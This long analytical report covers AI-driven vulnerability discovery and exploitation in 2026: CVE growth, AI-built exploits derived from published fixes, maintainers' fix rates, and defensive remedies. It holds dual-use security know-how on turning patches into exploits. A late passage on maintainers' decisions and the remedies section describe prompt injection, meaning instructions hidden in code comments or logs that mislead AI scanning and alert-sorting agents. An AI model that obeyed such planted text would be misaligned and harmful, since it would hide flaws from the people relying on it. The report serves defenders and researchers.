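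AI is probably responsible for a large part of those 38,000. The growth began as capable models spread, affected every class of vulnerability, and was fastest among vendors, who can run AI systems on their own code. The records list 10,326 different credited finders from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. People and groups with no earlier credit received 70% of the credits, after their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025. This is consistent with AI having made it easier for beginners to find flaws, as it did for the reporter who found one in a WordPress add-on.

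But none of this evidence separates the effect of AI from that of other changes that happened at the same time. Companies spent more on searching for flaws, some issuers may have changed how they file records, and publicity about AI may have led more people to look for flaws, with or without AI. The rise coincided with the spread of AI systems, and AI probably caused much of it, but nobody can yet give a percentage with any confidence. A standard field in CVE records for the tool that found the vulnerability could help.

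### Whether Google's analysis agrees

Google's threat analysts found the same surge in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on September 30 and covering January 2025 to August 2026. Their monthly count of new vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Their January figure is higher than that of Lbath and colleagues, so the two groups must count somewhat differently, but both counts more than doubled within the year.

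Google's analysts also compared vulnerabilities that AI had probably discovered with all the others. The table combines figures from Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) and from Antipov. Remote code execution (RCE) means an attacker can run a program on someone else's machine over a network. The risk ratings are Google's own, not CVSS scores.

| | Probably found by AI | Other vulnerabilities |
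|---|---|---|
| Allows remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| High risk | 4% | 3% |

Lbath and colleagues found that records naming an AI system were about as likely to be rated critical or high as other records from the same issuers. Google's figures seem to conflict with this finding, but they compare AI discoveries with vulnerabilities in all kinds of software. If AI teams mostly search software in which half of all vulnerabilities allow remote code execution, about half of their discoveries will too, even if AI is no better than people at finding dangerous flaws.

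Google's analysts give much the same explanation. They think the pattern largely reflects research programs' decisions to direct AI systems at infrastructure and other sensitive code (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). If the choice of target explains most of the difference, the two studies are consistent. Google's figures show that AI systems find serious vulnerabilities, but not that using AI makes a discovery more likely to be serious.

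The groups are also imperfect. Some vulnerabilities in the second column probably involved AI that nobody mentioned, which would make the real difference larger than it looks. But companies are more likely to publicize their AI system's impressive discoveries than its trivial ones, which would make the difference look too large. Google notes that cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE record, so those discoveries are missing.

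More than half of recent records have a critical or high CVSS rating, but only about 3% of the August vulnerabilities were high risk by Google's standard. Google calls a vulnerability high risk if an attacker could exploit it reliably, usually on a wide scale, with a notable direct effect and no major obstacle. The monthly number of these rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, an increase of 167%, while the total number of vulnerabilities rose by 113%. Serious vulnerabilities are growing faster than the rest on both scales.

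## Whether attacks have followed

AI systems now find large numbers of serious flaws, and attackers can use many of the same models. But by early December 2026, only a few public reports described attacks in which AI had probably built the exploit. Figures on how quickly attackers exploit new flaws seem to conflict, partly because they measure different things.

### The criminal zero-day of May 2026

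The zero-day exploit that Google's analysts found in criminals' possession in May 2026 was a script for bypassing two-factor authentication, the extra check that follows a password. It worked against a popular free tool for administering computers over the web. According to Google, prominent criminal groups were planning to use it together against many targets.

The analysts had "high confidence" that a model had helped to find the flaw and build the exploit. Much of their evidence is the style of the code. The script was full of tutorial-like explanations and detailed help menus, and it had the textbook-like layout common in code from language models. It also included a severity score that a model had apparently made up.

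This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Someone who had found the flaw by hand could have asked a chatbot to write the same script. Google's analysts also point to the type of flaw as evidence that a model found it. A programmer's assumption about what to trust contradicted the tool's own rule requiring the second check. Fuzzers and scanners tend to miss logic flaws like this, while a model may notice the contradiction, but people notice such contradictions too. Google doesn't believe its own model, Gemini, was involved, so it presumably had no record of the conversation that could settle the question.

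The exploit was seriously limited because it worked only for someone who already had a valid user name and password. The criminals would have needed to steal or buy these for every target, which makes a mass campaign harder. The made-up severity score was also a mistake, but it would not stop the script from running.

Google alerted the tool's maker and said that this "may have prevented its use". Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* says more firmly that the disclosure came before the groups could carry out their plan. The case therefore shows that criminals had an exploit that AI probably wrote, but not that they used it to break into anything.

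### Attacks built on published fixes

The automated system that Google described in November 2026 is more worrying. Riley reports that analysts found it on a server that its operator had left exposed. The system continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each announced fix. When it identified a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it, with no person involved. It used several models, some of which ran locally, where no AI company could monitor them or cut off access.

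The evidence of automation is stronger here than in the May case, because the analysts had the system itself and not just a script it had produced. The victims' data on the server suggests that the operator was most interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. The server also held ordinary tools for guessing passwords and keeping control of hacked sites. Some or all of the data may have been stolen with those tools, so we can't tell from the discovery how often the AI-built exploits worked.

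Riley also describes a campaign with many more victims. In late August, attackers used two flaws in PaperCut's print management software together as zero-days. Within a day of the flaws' disclosure, researchers had used language models to build working exploits. Four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise tracked a campaign that hit hundreds of organizations, and in one of them the intruder gained control of the network within minutes. GreyNoise believes that the attackers relied on language models to build their exploits, but a skilled person could have built them in four days without AI.

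### Why a published fix helps an attacker

Someone looking for a zero-day has to search a whole program and may find nothing. A published fix shows that a flaw exists, and comparing the old and new versions shows which lines changed. An attacker still has to work out what was wrong with the old code, how to reach it and how to exploit it, but this may mean studying a few dozen lines instead of millions. The attacker can also test the exploit on both versions, since a correct one works on the old version and fails on the new one.

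Once a fix is released, an exploit works only against people who have not installed the fix. If the exploit takes 30 days to build, a user who installs the fix after 19 days is safe. If AI cuts the building time to one day, the same user is exposed for 18 days. A company that takes 180 days to update was already exposed for 150 days, and its exposure rises only to 179. Faster exploits therefore make the biggest difference to people who update fairly promptly and used to be safe.

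Cheaper exploits also hurt slow updaters by making more flaws worth attacking. When exploits were expensive, attackers ignored most of the flaws that updates fixed. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, expect the change to hurt industrial equipment and medical devices in particular.

The study gives examples of how long attackers used to take. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft released the fix for the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, a part of Google that investigates break-ins, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

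### What models can build from a fix

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic report that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows. It built the first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8, which was available to the public, built two of the Firefox exploits and none of the Windows ones.

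Mozilla develops Firefox in the open, so a fix appears in the public code before the release that contains it. The median delay for the fixes in the study was 19 days. For the flaw that Mythos Preview exploited in under an hour, the delay was 18 days. The full patch gap is longer, because users still have to install the release.

An attacker would need more than these exploits to take over someone else's computer. The Firefox exploits worked against the part of the browser that runs websites' code, tested on its own, and the complete browser has further protections. The Windows exploits were local privilege escalations, so an attacker would already need an ordinary account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also note that a real attacker has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

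Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to lead to exploits. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a complete exploit for one rated "unlikely". These results matter for anyone who decides which fixes to install first. Xiao and colleagues think Microsoft's ratings reflect what human researchers can do and may need to change.

In October, Epoch AI published *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study of attacks on the complete browser. It reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. In each case, an attacker could read a file on a person's computer once that person visited a web page. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards intervened.

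The $1,000 figure leaves out most of what the work cost. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, or about $17,000 for each release. Some of that went into a test environment and preliminary trials, which an attacker would not have to repeat for every release, so later attacks would cost less. But a beginner could not have gotten this result just by spending $1,000.

The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also relied on a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's protections. A published fix alone was not enough to produce them, and the successes were not independent because they shared this second flaw. Mozilla repaired it on October 27, which should make similar attacks harder until someone finds another like it. The team spent about another $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome, which failed, though Ament and colleagues warn that such attempts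 might succeed with better instructions or a stronger model.

### What the overall figures show

If many attackers were doing what these models did in tests, attacks should come sooner after disclosure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds a flaw to its public catalogue once it has reliable evidence of an attack. Lbath and colleagues measured the delay between the publication of a flaw's CVE record and its listing, counting only flaws listed within 90 days. The median was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. The 2026 figure covers records published up to mid-July.

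Other figures seem to show attackers getting faster.

| Data from | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | CVE record | Listing as exploited | Median of 2 to 5 days every year, 2022 to 2026 |
| Mandiant | Fix | First observed attack | Mean of 63 days in 2018–2019, 5 in 2023 and an estimated −7 in 2025 |
| VulnCheck | CVE record | Exploitation | Average of 120 days in 2025 and 80 in the first half of 2026 |
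| Public exploit collections | CVE record | First public exploit code | Median of 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025 and 5 in 2026 |

The last row is surprising, because exploits should appear sooner if AI makes them easier to build. But people who build exploits don't have to publish them, and attackers have good reason not to.

VulnCheck also looked at whether attackers prefer flaws found with AI. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that the company identified 1,061 such flaws from the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is in line with the rate for all flaws. With only 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.8% to 2.2%, so attackers could be somewhat more or less likely to exploit AI-discovered flaws than others.

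This result eases the fear that publishing AI discoveries would give attackers more useful flaws to exploit, but it provides little evidence about whether attackers use AI themselves. Most people who get public credit for finding flaws are trying to have them fixed, and an attacker can use AI to exploit a flaw that a person found by hand. The largest AI search programs also began only in April and May, as CyberScoop notes.

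The number of exploited flaws has risen. According to Greig, Google counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At the 2025 rate, the eight-month count would have been about 85. Google's analysts attribute the rise to attackers' rapid use of the most dangerous n-days rather than to a surge in new zero-days. Some increase was likely anyway, because the growth in CVE records gave attackers more flaws to choose from.

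### Why the figures can all be true

The mean and median delay between a fix and an attack can differ widely. Suppose attackers exploit five flaws, with delays of −60, 2, 3, 5 and 15 days, where a negative delay means the attack came before the fix. The mean is −7 days, but the median, the middle value, is 3 days. Four of the five attacks came after the fix, but one long-running zero-day attack pulls the mean below zero.

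In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, Czarniak (2026) infers from Mandiant's mean of −7 days that attackers "often" exploit flaws a week before a fix exists. That may be true, but the mean alone isn't enough to establish it. In the example, attackers exploited a flaw before its fix existed in only one of five cases, and they did so two months before the fix.

The example also shows why the mean is a poor test of whether AI has sped up n-day attacks. If attackers halved all four positive delays, the median would fall from 3 days to 1.5, but the mean would fall only from −7 to −9.5. Starting the zero-day attack a few weeks earlier would lower the mean much more.

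An exploit built from a released fix cannot come before that fix, so Mandiant's negative mean must come from zero-days or from cases like Firefox, where the repaired code was public before the release. Most of the fall also happened too early for AI to be the cause. The mean dropped by 70 days between 2018–2019 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had occurred by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software.

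Mandiant's average delay before the first attack is −7 days and VulnCheck's is 80, partly because they measure from different events. Suppose a fix appears in public code on June 1, the repaired version is released on June 20, the first attack happens on June 21 and the CVE record appears on June 22. The delay is 20 days from the public code, one day from the release and −1 day from the record. Such differences are usually too small to account for a gap of 87 days, and the difference between mean and median can't explain it either, so the two companies are probably also counting different sets of flaws.

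The drop in VulnCheck's average from 120 days to 80 may also be due, at least partly, to which flaws were counted. If the 2026 figure covers only flaws published in that half-year, it leaves out any that attackers will first use later, so the average would be lower even if attackers had not sped up.

### Explanations for the flat delay

Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have kept pace with the extra flaws, that attackers may not yet use AI at scale, or that the catalogues may not capture what attackers do. They think the records can't yet settle the matter. But the timing of the figures makes some explanations more likely than others.

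Vendors did keep fixing flaws at about their usual speed in 2026. But this can't explain much of the delay before the first attack, because an attack on one organization that updates late is enough to give CISA its evidence. To postpone the first attack, defenders would have to update nearly every machine within days. They are far from doing so. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon report that organizations had completely fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025. Defenders may have limited the number of victims, but these delays don't measure that.

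Slow adoption by attackers fits the dates better. Anthropic kept models of Mythos Preview's class from the public until June 9, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights only in late August. VulnCheck's figures end in June and the CISA figures in mid-July, so for most of the period they cover, attackers could not get the models that did best in the Anthropic and Epoch AI studies.

Google's analysts say attackers have widely adopted AI and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, warn that defenders should expect it to play some role in future attacks. But much of this use does not involve building exploits. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes an attacker who had already broken into an organization's cloud systems and then used AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. That attack, though serious, would not affect any measure of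 the time between disclosure and exploitation. Some attackers may also be holding back because unsupervised agents leave conspicuous traces, which Riley says makes them easier to detect for now.

The catalogues are also bad at showing the changes AI would most likely cause. CISA's median delay was already so low that it had little room to fall, and CISA lists between 24% and 30% of each year's flaws on or before the day of the CVE record. Part of the remaining delay is the time it takes someone to notice and report the attack, which faster exploits would not shorten. Each flaw also appears in the catalogue only once, so the catalogue would not change if an attacker used AI to hit ten times as many victims with the same flaw.

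Secret attacks may take much longer to come to light. Research from 2012, cited by Lbath and colleagues, found that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before anyone disclosed the flaw. At that pace, a spy agency's attack that began in June 2026 with an AI-built exploit would come to light in April 2027. John Hultquist of Google told Help Net Security that criminals often use zero-days quickly and against many targets, because extortion makes it hard to exploit one quietly for long. The records are therefore a better guide to criminal attacks than to attacks by spies.

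The most likely explanation is that few attackers were using AI to build exploits in the first half of 2026. A modest speed-up during that period could have gone unnoticed, and the figures cannot rule out a larger one since then.

Events in October suggest that this may be changing. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a run of disclosures of critical flaws that people were calling "Black October". The worst was the PHP flaw that someone tried to exploit before the agreed period of secrecy ended. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several of the people who found it had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the secrecy broke down more than six hours early. This does not show that the attackers used AI.

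### What data would settle it

Counts of attempted and successful attacks would help more than another measure of delay, because the explanations predict different counts. Researchers can count attempts with decoys, which are vulnerable machines put online to attract attackers. Decoys record attempts no matter how quickly real organizations update their software. Companies that investigate break-ins, and insurers that pay for the losses, know how many attacks succeeded and often which flaw the intruder used.

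| Explanation | Attempts on decoys | Successful break-ins | Break-ins through flaws the catalogue does not list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders kept pace | Rise | Little change | Little change |
| Few attackers have adopted AI for exploits | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| The catalogue misses the attacks | May rise | Rise | Rise |

The decoys would need to run many kinds of software, including obscure programs, because cheap exploits should make neglected targets more attractive. They would miss an attacker who chose one victim carefully, so investigators' records matter most for detecting spying.

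Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents. Even a clear rise in break-ins would not show that AI caused it. To show that, investigators would have to record signs of AI use in the exploits they recover, as Google did in May, and AI companies would have to check those exploits against their own logs. Company logs will not help when attackers run open-weight models on their own machines, so captured servers like the one Google found in November may remain the best evidence.

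Better figures on delay should also be available soon. Lbath and colleagues include a CVE record in their analysis of attacks only once it is at least 104 days old. Every flaw disclosed in September 2026, the first full month in which anyone could download GLM-5.3, will have reached that age by mid-January 2027.

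## What defenders should change

Finding flaws used to be the slow and expensive part of securing software. AI systems have made it much cheaper, but people still have to check each report, release a fix and install it. Defenders would therefore gain most by speeding up those later steps and writing software that needs fewer fixes.

### How many reported flaws maintainers fix

The share of reported flaws that maintainers fix varies greatly with how the reports reach them. Lbath and colleagues compared nine sets of reports, some from before language models could find many flaws.

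| Route | Program | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the project's own testing | OSS-Fuzz | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Selected reports to outside maintainers | Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
| | Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 93% |
| | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 58% |
| Bulk reports to outside maintainers | syzbot, 2019 to 2023 | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| | Anthropic, checked by an outside firm | 1,871 | 25% |
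| | Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
| | XBOW | 1,060 | 12% |
| | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that fuzzes free software whose maintainers have signed up. Syzbot fuzzes the Linux kernel and automatically reports what it finds. Both sets of figures predate the AI surge, so low fix rates for bulk reports are not new.

The programs differ too much for a strict comparison. Project Zero mostly sends serious flaws to large vendors with paid security staff. The OSS-Fuzz and syzbot figures cover fixes within 90 days, while the others cover all fixes up to a certain date and include reports that had just arrived. Patch the Planet is OpenAI's program for free software. Trail of Bits, the security company that runs it with OpenAI, says the program's total also includes reports closed during checking.

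The age of the reports explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to free software projects and knew of 97 patches, according to the company's count as relayed in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of that group after more than five months, whereas OSS-Fuzz users fixed 71% in three months. Maintainers may have made some fixes that Anthropic doesn't know about, but it would take a great many to close that gap.

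Between those two dates, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and learned of about three patches a day. Maintainers had replied to 71% of the reports by November, so most of the delay comes after someone has read the report. Anthropic also has a backlog. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate findings its models had produced, and the company says human review is the step that limits the pace.

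In the two Anthropic rows, reports that were checked first were fixed at five times the rate of unchecked ones, but checking may not explain the whole difference. The firms check critical and high-severity findings first, and maintainers would fix more of those anyway. The unchecked reports may also be newer.

### How long a fix takes

For flaws that vendors do fix, the time from report to release has barely changed. Lbath and colleagues calculated yearly medians of 96 to 119 days from a sample of 1,417 Zero Day Initiative advisories, none of which credits an AI system. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixes.

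This steadiness is only partly reassuring, because the median leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed. Suppose a vendor receives ten reports one year and fixes each flaw in 100 days. If it receives 100 reports the next year, fixes ten of the flaws in 100 days each and leaves the rest, the median is still 100 days. The Zero Day Initiative also gives vendors 120 days before it publishes a flaw, and many probably plan around that deadline.

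Chrome is faster and has improved. In 2026 it took 36 to 45 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders, compared with a median of 44 days in 2025 and 50 days between 2020 and 2023. When a report credited an AI system, the fix took 16 to 26 days. AI may not be the reason, since those reports may concern more urgent flaws or include better evidence. But they show that a well-staffed team can handle AI-assisted reports quickly.

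### How a queue grows

A team that can assess six reports a day and receives ten falls behind by four a day. After 30 days, 120 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait 20 days. If nothing changes, after about four and a half months the wait reaches 90 days, the usual disclosure deadline, and reports that arrive later will pass that deadline before anyone reads them.

Better reports can lengthen the queue because they take longer to assess. A maintainer can often reject an invented report in minutes, but has to follow a plausible one through the code, work out who could exploit the flaw and plan a fix. If the average report takes 50% longer to assess, the same team gets through four a day instead of six, and 180 are waiting after 30 days. Curl's maintainers saw roughly this in 2026, when the invented reports disappeared and the workload grew.

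Reports help with the queue only if they take less time to assess. If each one came with a working demonstration and a working fix, and this halved the assessment time, the team could assess 12 a day and would have no queue.

### Whether repair is the real limit

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, set out the costs behind this problem. "Bugonomics" is their word for the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. In their model, each flaw that maintainers accept costs

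(C<sub>G</sub> + C<sub>V</sub> + C<sub>R</sub> + C<sub>T</sub>) / N

where C<sub>G</sub> is the cost of generating candidate findings, C<sub>V</sub> the cost of checking them, C<sub>R</sub> the cost of preparing patches and tests, and C<sub>T</sub> the cost of the maintainers' own sorting, review and release work. N is the number of flaws they accept. AI has mainly lowered C<sub>G</sub>, and in free software much of the rest falls on volunteers.

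Pesoli and colleagues' main example is an early 2026 search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, or one for every 5.1 reports. Pesoli and colleagues assume that each report takes half an hour to two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour, so checking all 112 would cost $5,600 to $56,000. Anthropic didn't publish the cost of the search, so they assume it was $5,000 to $20,000.

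With those ranges, making the search free would reduce the combined cost of searching and checking by between 8% and 78%. The example therefore shows only that checking could be the larger expense. Pesoli and colleagues present these figures as a rough guide and say that nobody has published the costs of patch review and release.

One proposal is to judge a search by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. Suppose one company sends 100 reports that each take maintainers an hour and lead to 20 fixes, while another sends 20 that each take half an hour and lead to 15. The first company produced more fixes, but the second produced 1.5 an hour against the first's 0.2. At those rates, a project with ten spare hours a month would get 15 fixes from the second company's reports and about two from the first's.

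*After Cheap Discovery* (2026) argues that the cost of repairing flaws will fall more slowly than the cost of finding them, even though AI systems can also write patches, because writing the patch is a small part of the expense. Someone also has to check that the change breaks nothing else, adapt it to older versions that people still use, schedule a release and get customers to upgrade. The article acknowledges that there is no known published cost breakdown, and that its argument fails if writing patches turns out to be the main cost.

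At one count, Patch the Planet had found 2,055 issues and had patches for only 679 of them, according to Trail of Bits. Projects had merged 472 of those patches, or 70%. Most of the unfixed issues had no patch yet, so writing patches was still a large part of the problem in that program. The merge rate could fall, though, if the engineers started with the easiest or most serious issues. An AI agent has also adapted Linux fixes to older versions well enough for maintainers to accept them, so at least that part of the work is getting easier.

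### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed remedies as strong, moderate or weak. A strong grade requires a measured improvement in security in large-scale use, confirmed by a second organization or over several years, and reported by someone other than the remedy's seller. A moderate grade requires a measured result on real software that doesn't come only from the seller. Remedies that meet neither standard are graded weak. The table lists ten of the 15.

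| Remedy | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Strong | Memory flaws fell from 76% of Android platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025 |
| Removing reachable code | Moderate | Cutting unneeded parts from an operating system kernel removed 50% to 85% of what attackers could target |
| Isolating components | Moderate | Reports of one kind of Chrome flaw fell from 9 to 2 in six months |
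| Updating by default | Moderate | Half of vulnerable machines had the fix after 27 days, against 41 days with manual updates |
| Scanning one's own code | Moderate | Three vendors shipped many times more fixes |
| Automatic updates of software components | Moderate | Projects accepted 65% of the updates, and 3% broke the build |
| AI-written patches with human review | Moderate | Maintainers merged 69% of one program's patches |
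| Requiring proof with each report | Weak | Two bounty programs adopted it, with no measured effect |
| Automatic patch checking | Weak | An AI reviewer agreed with careful human review on 85% of fixes in a benchmark |
| AI-based intrusion detection | Weak | A vendor reported 80% precision over 120 days |

**Memory-safe languages.** Programs in C and C++ can read or write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. Languages such as Rust prevent this or stop the program when it happens, and would have blocked Heartbleed's read past the end of a message. The Android figure is the share of flaws that involve memory, so it could fall because people found more flaws of other kinds. If the number of other flaws had stayed the same, the number of memory flaws would have fallen by at least 92%. Android's developers measured the share themselves, but the trend has lasted for years.

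The strong evidence for memory-safe languages concerns new code, while many of the flaws AI systems now find are in old code. Language models have so far translated C programs of at most a few thousand lines into safe Rust. A memory-safe language also does not prevent mistaken permissions, such as one that lets a clerk open another branch's invoices.

**Removing and isolating code.** An attacker can't use a flaw in code that is no longer there. One vendor, working with a language model, removed a fifth of the code that outsiders can reach before logging in to OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access. However, somebody may have needed the deleted feature. Where the code has to stay, developers can separate it so that a flaw in one part doesn't expose the others. Chrome does this by running different websites in separate processes. Reports of the kind of flaw this protects against fell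 from 9 to 2. Those numbers are small, but the protection also covers 94 such flaws reported between 2014 and 2018.

**Updating by default.** Silent updates are clearly better than manual ones, but the measured speeds are too slow to stop exploits that appear within a day of a fix. If silent updates reach half of machines in 27 days, and the same share of the remaining machines updates each day, 84% are still vulnerable after a week, compared with 89% for manual updates. These measurements are more than ten years old, though, and a modern browser may update much faster.

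**Scanning one's own code.** The three vendors' figures count the fixes they shipped, not the flaws that remain. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides better evidence by comparing firms in Project Glasswing with Chinese technology firms that could not get Mythos Preview. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures, an increase of about 36 flaws per firm each month, and took no longer to fix them.

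Mosk also found that the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the program. The number of exploited flaws didn't change, and the share can fall simply because the total has risen, so the drop isn't necessarily a victory for defenders. The result suggests that the extra disclosures didn't lead to extra attacks, which had been a serious worry.

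These are large American firms that Anthropic chose, and the Chinese firms operate under different disclosure rules. Mosk checked the result against other large firms, but only until May. Many more organizations got access after that. The study doesn't show that a volunteer project would keep up as well.

**AI-based detection and patch checking** have the weakest support of the remedies defenders are now buying. In one test, an AI system that sorted security alerts missed at least 40.4% of those caused by an attack. In another, an attacker misled a model by planting text in the logs it was reading. Better systems may avoid both problems, but nobody has yet shown this in large independent tests.

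Lbath and colleagues found no source that tests any of the 15 remedies against attackers who use AI. The remedies with the strongest evidence should still help, because they remove flaws or limit the damage no matter how the attacker found a way in.

### Whether the surge will end

Some practitioners expect the flood of reports to end once AI systems have searched the existing code. Linus Torvalds calls AI-discovered bugs "short-term pain" with long-term benefits, according to Slashdot's *How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel Bugs*. In an online comment, Avery Pennarun argues that the only stable outcome is for developers to release fewer flaws, which will make finding them hard again. Filippo Valsorda, who helps maintain the Go programming language, quotes this comment in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) but is more cautious. He expects present conditions to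 last at least as long as the models keep improving, and says he has no idea what his profession will look like after that.

Alex Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, makes the opposing case in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* ("vulnpocalypse" is a popular nickname for the surge). He argues that teams that fix flaws one by one will either fall behind or have no time for anything else. He wants them to use each flaw as a clue to a whole class of flaws, and then make that class impossible.

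His example is an old business application of a few hundred thousand lines. Its pages built database commands by pasting in whatever a user had typed, so users could insert commands of their own. The team added one function that kept commands and user text separate, and changed every query in the program to use it. An automatic check then rejected any new code that bypassed the function. Within a week or two the team had removed thousands of flaws, which did not return.

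Gaynor anticipates the objection that an overwhelmed team has no time for large changes. He answers that the team should accept slightly slower fixes for individual flaws and make large changes in useful steps. That is sensible for minor flaws, but delaying the repair of a flaw that attackers are already using would be reckless.

One old application with the same mistake on every page is a favorable case. A library that thousands of other programs depend on can't change its behavior as freely, and its flaws may have little in common. Gaynor acknowledges that some flaws have no neat general remedy, but he says that six of the ten most common causes of known exploited flaws in 2025 have one, including the top three. The Android figures support his argument on a much larger scale.

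Both sides could be right, because searching old code can end the surge while the number of flaws that remain depends on how many new ones developers add. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws that AI systems can find. Each year, people find and fix half of them, and developers then add 200 new ones. There are 500 fixes in the first year, 350 in the second and 275 in the third, and the number eventually settles at 200. The surge is over by then, but the program still begins each year with 400 flaws. If developers added only 50 flaws a year, it would eventually begin each year with 100 flaws, and people would fix 50 of them.

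The example assumes that people can fix every flaw they find, which hasn't been true for most bulk reports so far. It also assumes that the models stay the same. A better model would find flaws outside the first 1,000 and start a new surge. Public records can't yet show whether the surge is temporary, but the number of disclosed flaws was still rising in October 2026, so defenders shouldn't plan on it ending soon.

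### Decisions for maintainers

Maintainers should scan their own code, ideally before each release. This advice has been partly tested at large vendors. It fits Valsorda's argument that outside reports are no longer special, because maintainers can run the same models and sorting an inbox full of reports is about as hard as sorting a model's output. He makes an exception for extremely severe flaws and for reporters the project already trusts. A small project should start with a few exposed components, since a full scan may produce more findings than its maintainers can handle.

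The scanning agent needs protection too. Czarniak points out that someone can hide instructions to an AI agent, such as to ignore a flaw, in a comment or a third-party component. He advises running the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions, and limiting its access to the code under review.

Minor flaws can go through the ordinary public bug tracker, as they now do at curl. Open Source Security's *Rules of security* (2026) estimates, without data, that handling a report in secret takes at least ten times as much work as handling an ordinary bug. At that ratio, if nine reports in ten are minor, handling those in public cuts the total work by 81%. Even if secrecy only doubles the work, the cut is 45%. Attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, but Open Source Security replies that they can do the same with ordinary bugs. If someone finds such a combination,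 the maintainers can raise the severity and fix it sooner. Nobody has measured how this policy affects security.

A memory-safe language is the best-tested choice for new code. Maintainers of old code can delete features that few people use and look for repeated mistakes that one change could prevent.

### Decisions for organizations that run others' software

Most organizations can't fix the software they use, so their main task is to install fixes quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Anthropic's Mythos Is Here* places the crisis in the gap between a fix's release and its installation. Organizations should turn on automatic updates where a failed update would do little harm. Elsewhere, they should test updates quickly before installing them. The evidence for automatic updates is moderate. Lbath and colleagues also advise measuring how long each fix takes to reach the organization's machines.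 This advice is untested but takes little effort to follow.

When there are too many fixes to install at once, the severity rating alone is a poor guide. Czarniak, who works at Mandiant, suggests a score out of 100:

Score = 0.2 × severity + 0.4 × asset + 0.4 × threat

Severity is the flaw's CVSS score times ten. The asset value depends on how exposed the machine is and how sensitive its data are, and the threat value depends on whether attackers are using the flaw. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 on an internal machine with no sensitive data, where an exploit is only theoretical, gets 98 for severity and 25 each for asset value and threat, for an overall score of about 40. A flaw with a CVSS score of 6.5 on a public server with customer data, which attackers are already exploiting, gets 65, 100 and 100, for an overall score of 93. Defenders should fix the second flaw first, despite its lower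 CVSS score.

The weights are only a sample, Mandiant sells this kind of advice, and Czarniak gives no measured results. AI makes the threat value less stable because a model may turn a theoretical exploit into a working one overnight. Czarniak's scale allows for this by giving a score of 75 to types of flaw that AI agents can easily exploit.

Some machines can't be updated, including ones in many hospitals and factories. Governments advise isolating these machines from the rest of the network, and security specialists advise giving each account only the access it needs. Lbath and colleagues found no measured results for either, but both should limit what an intruder can reach.

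### Decisions for people who send or pay for reports

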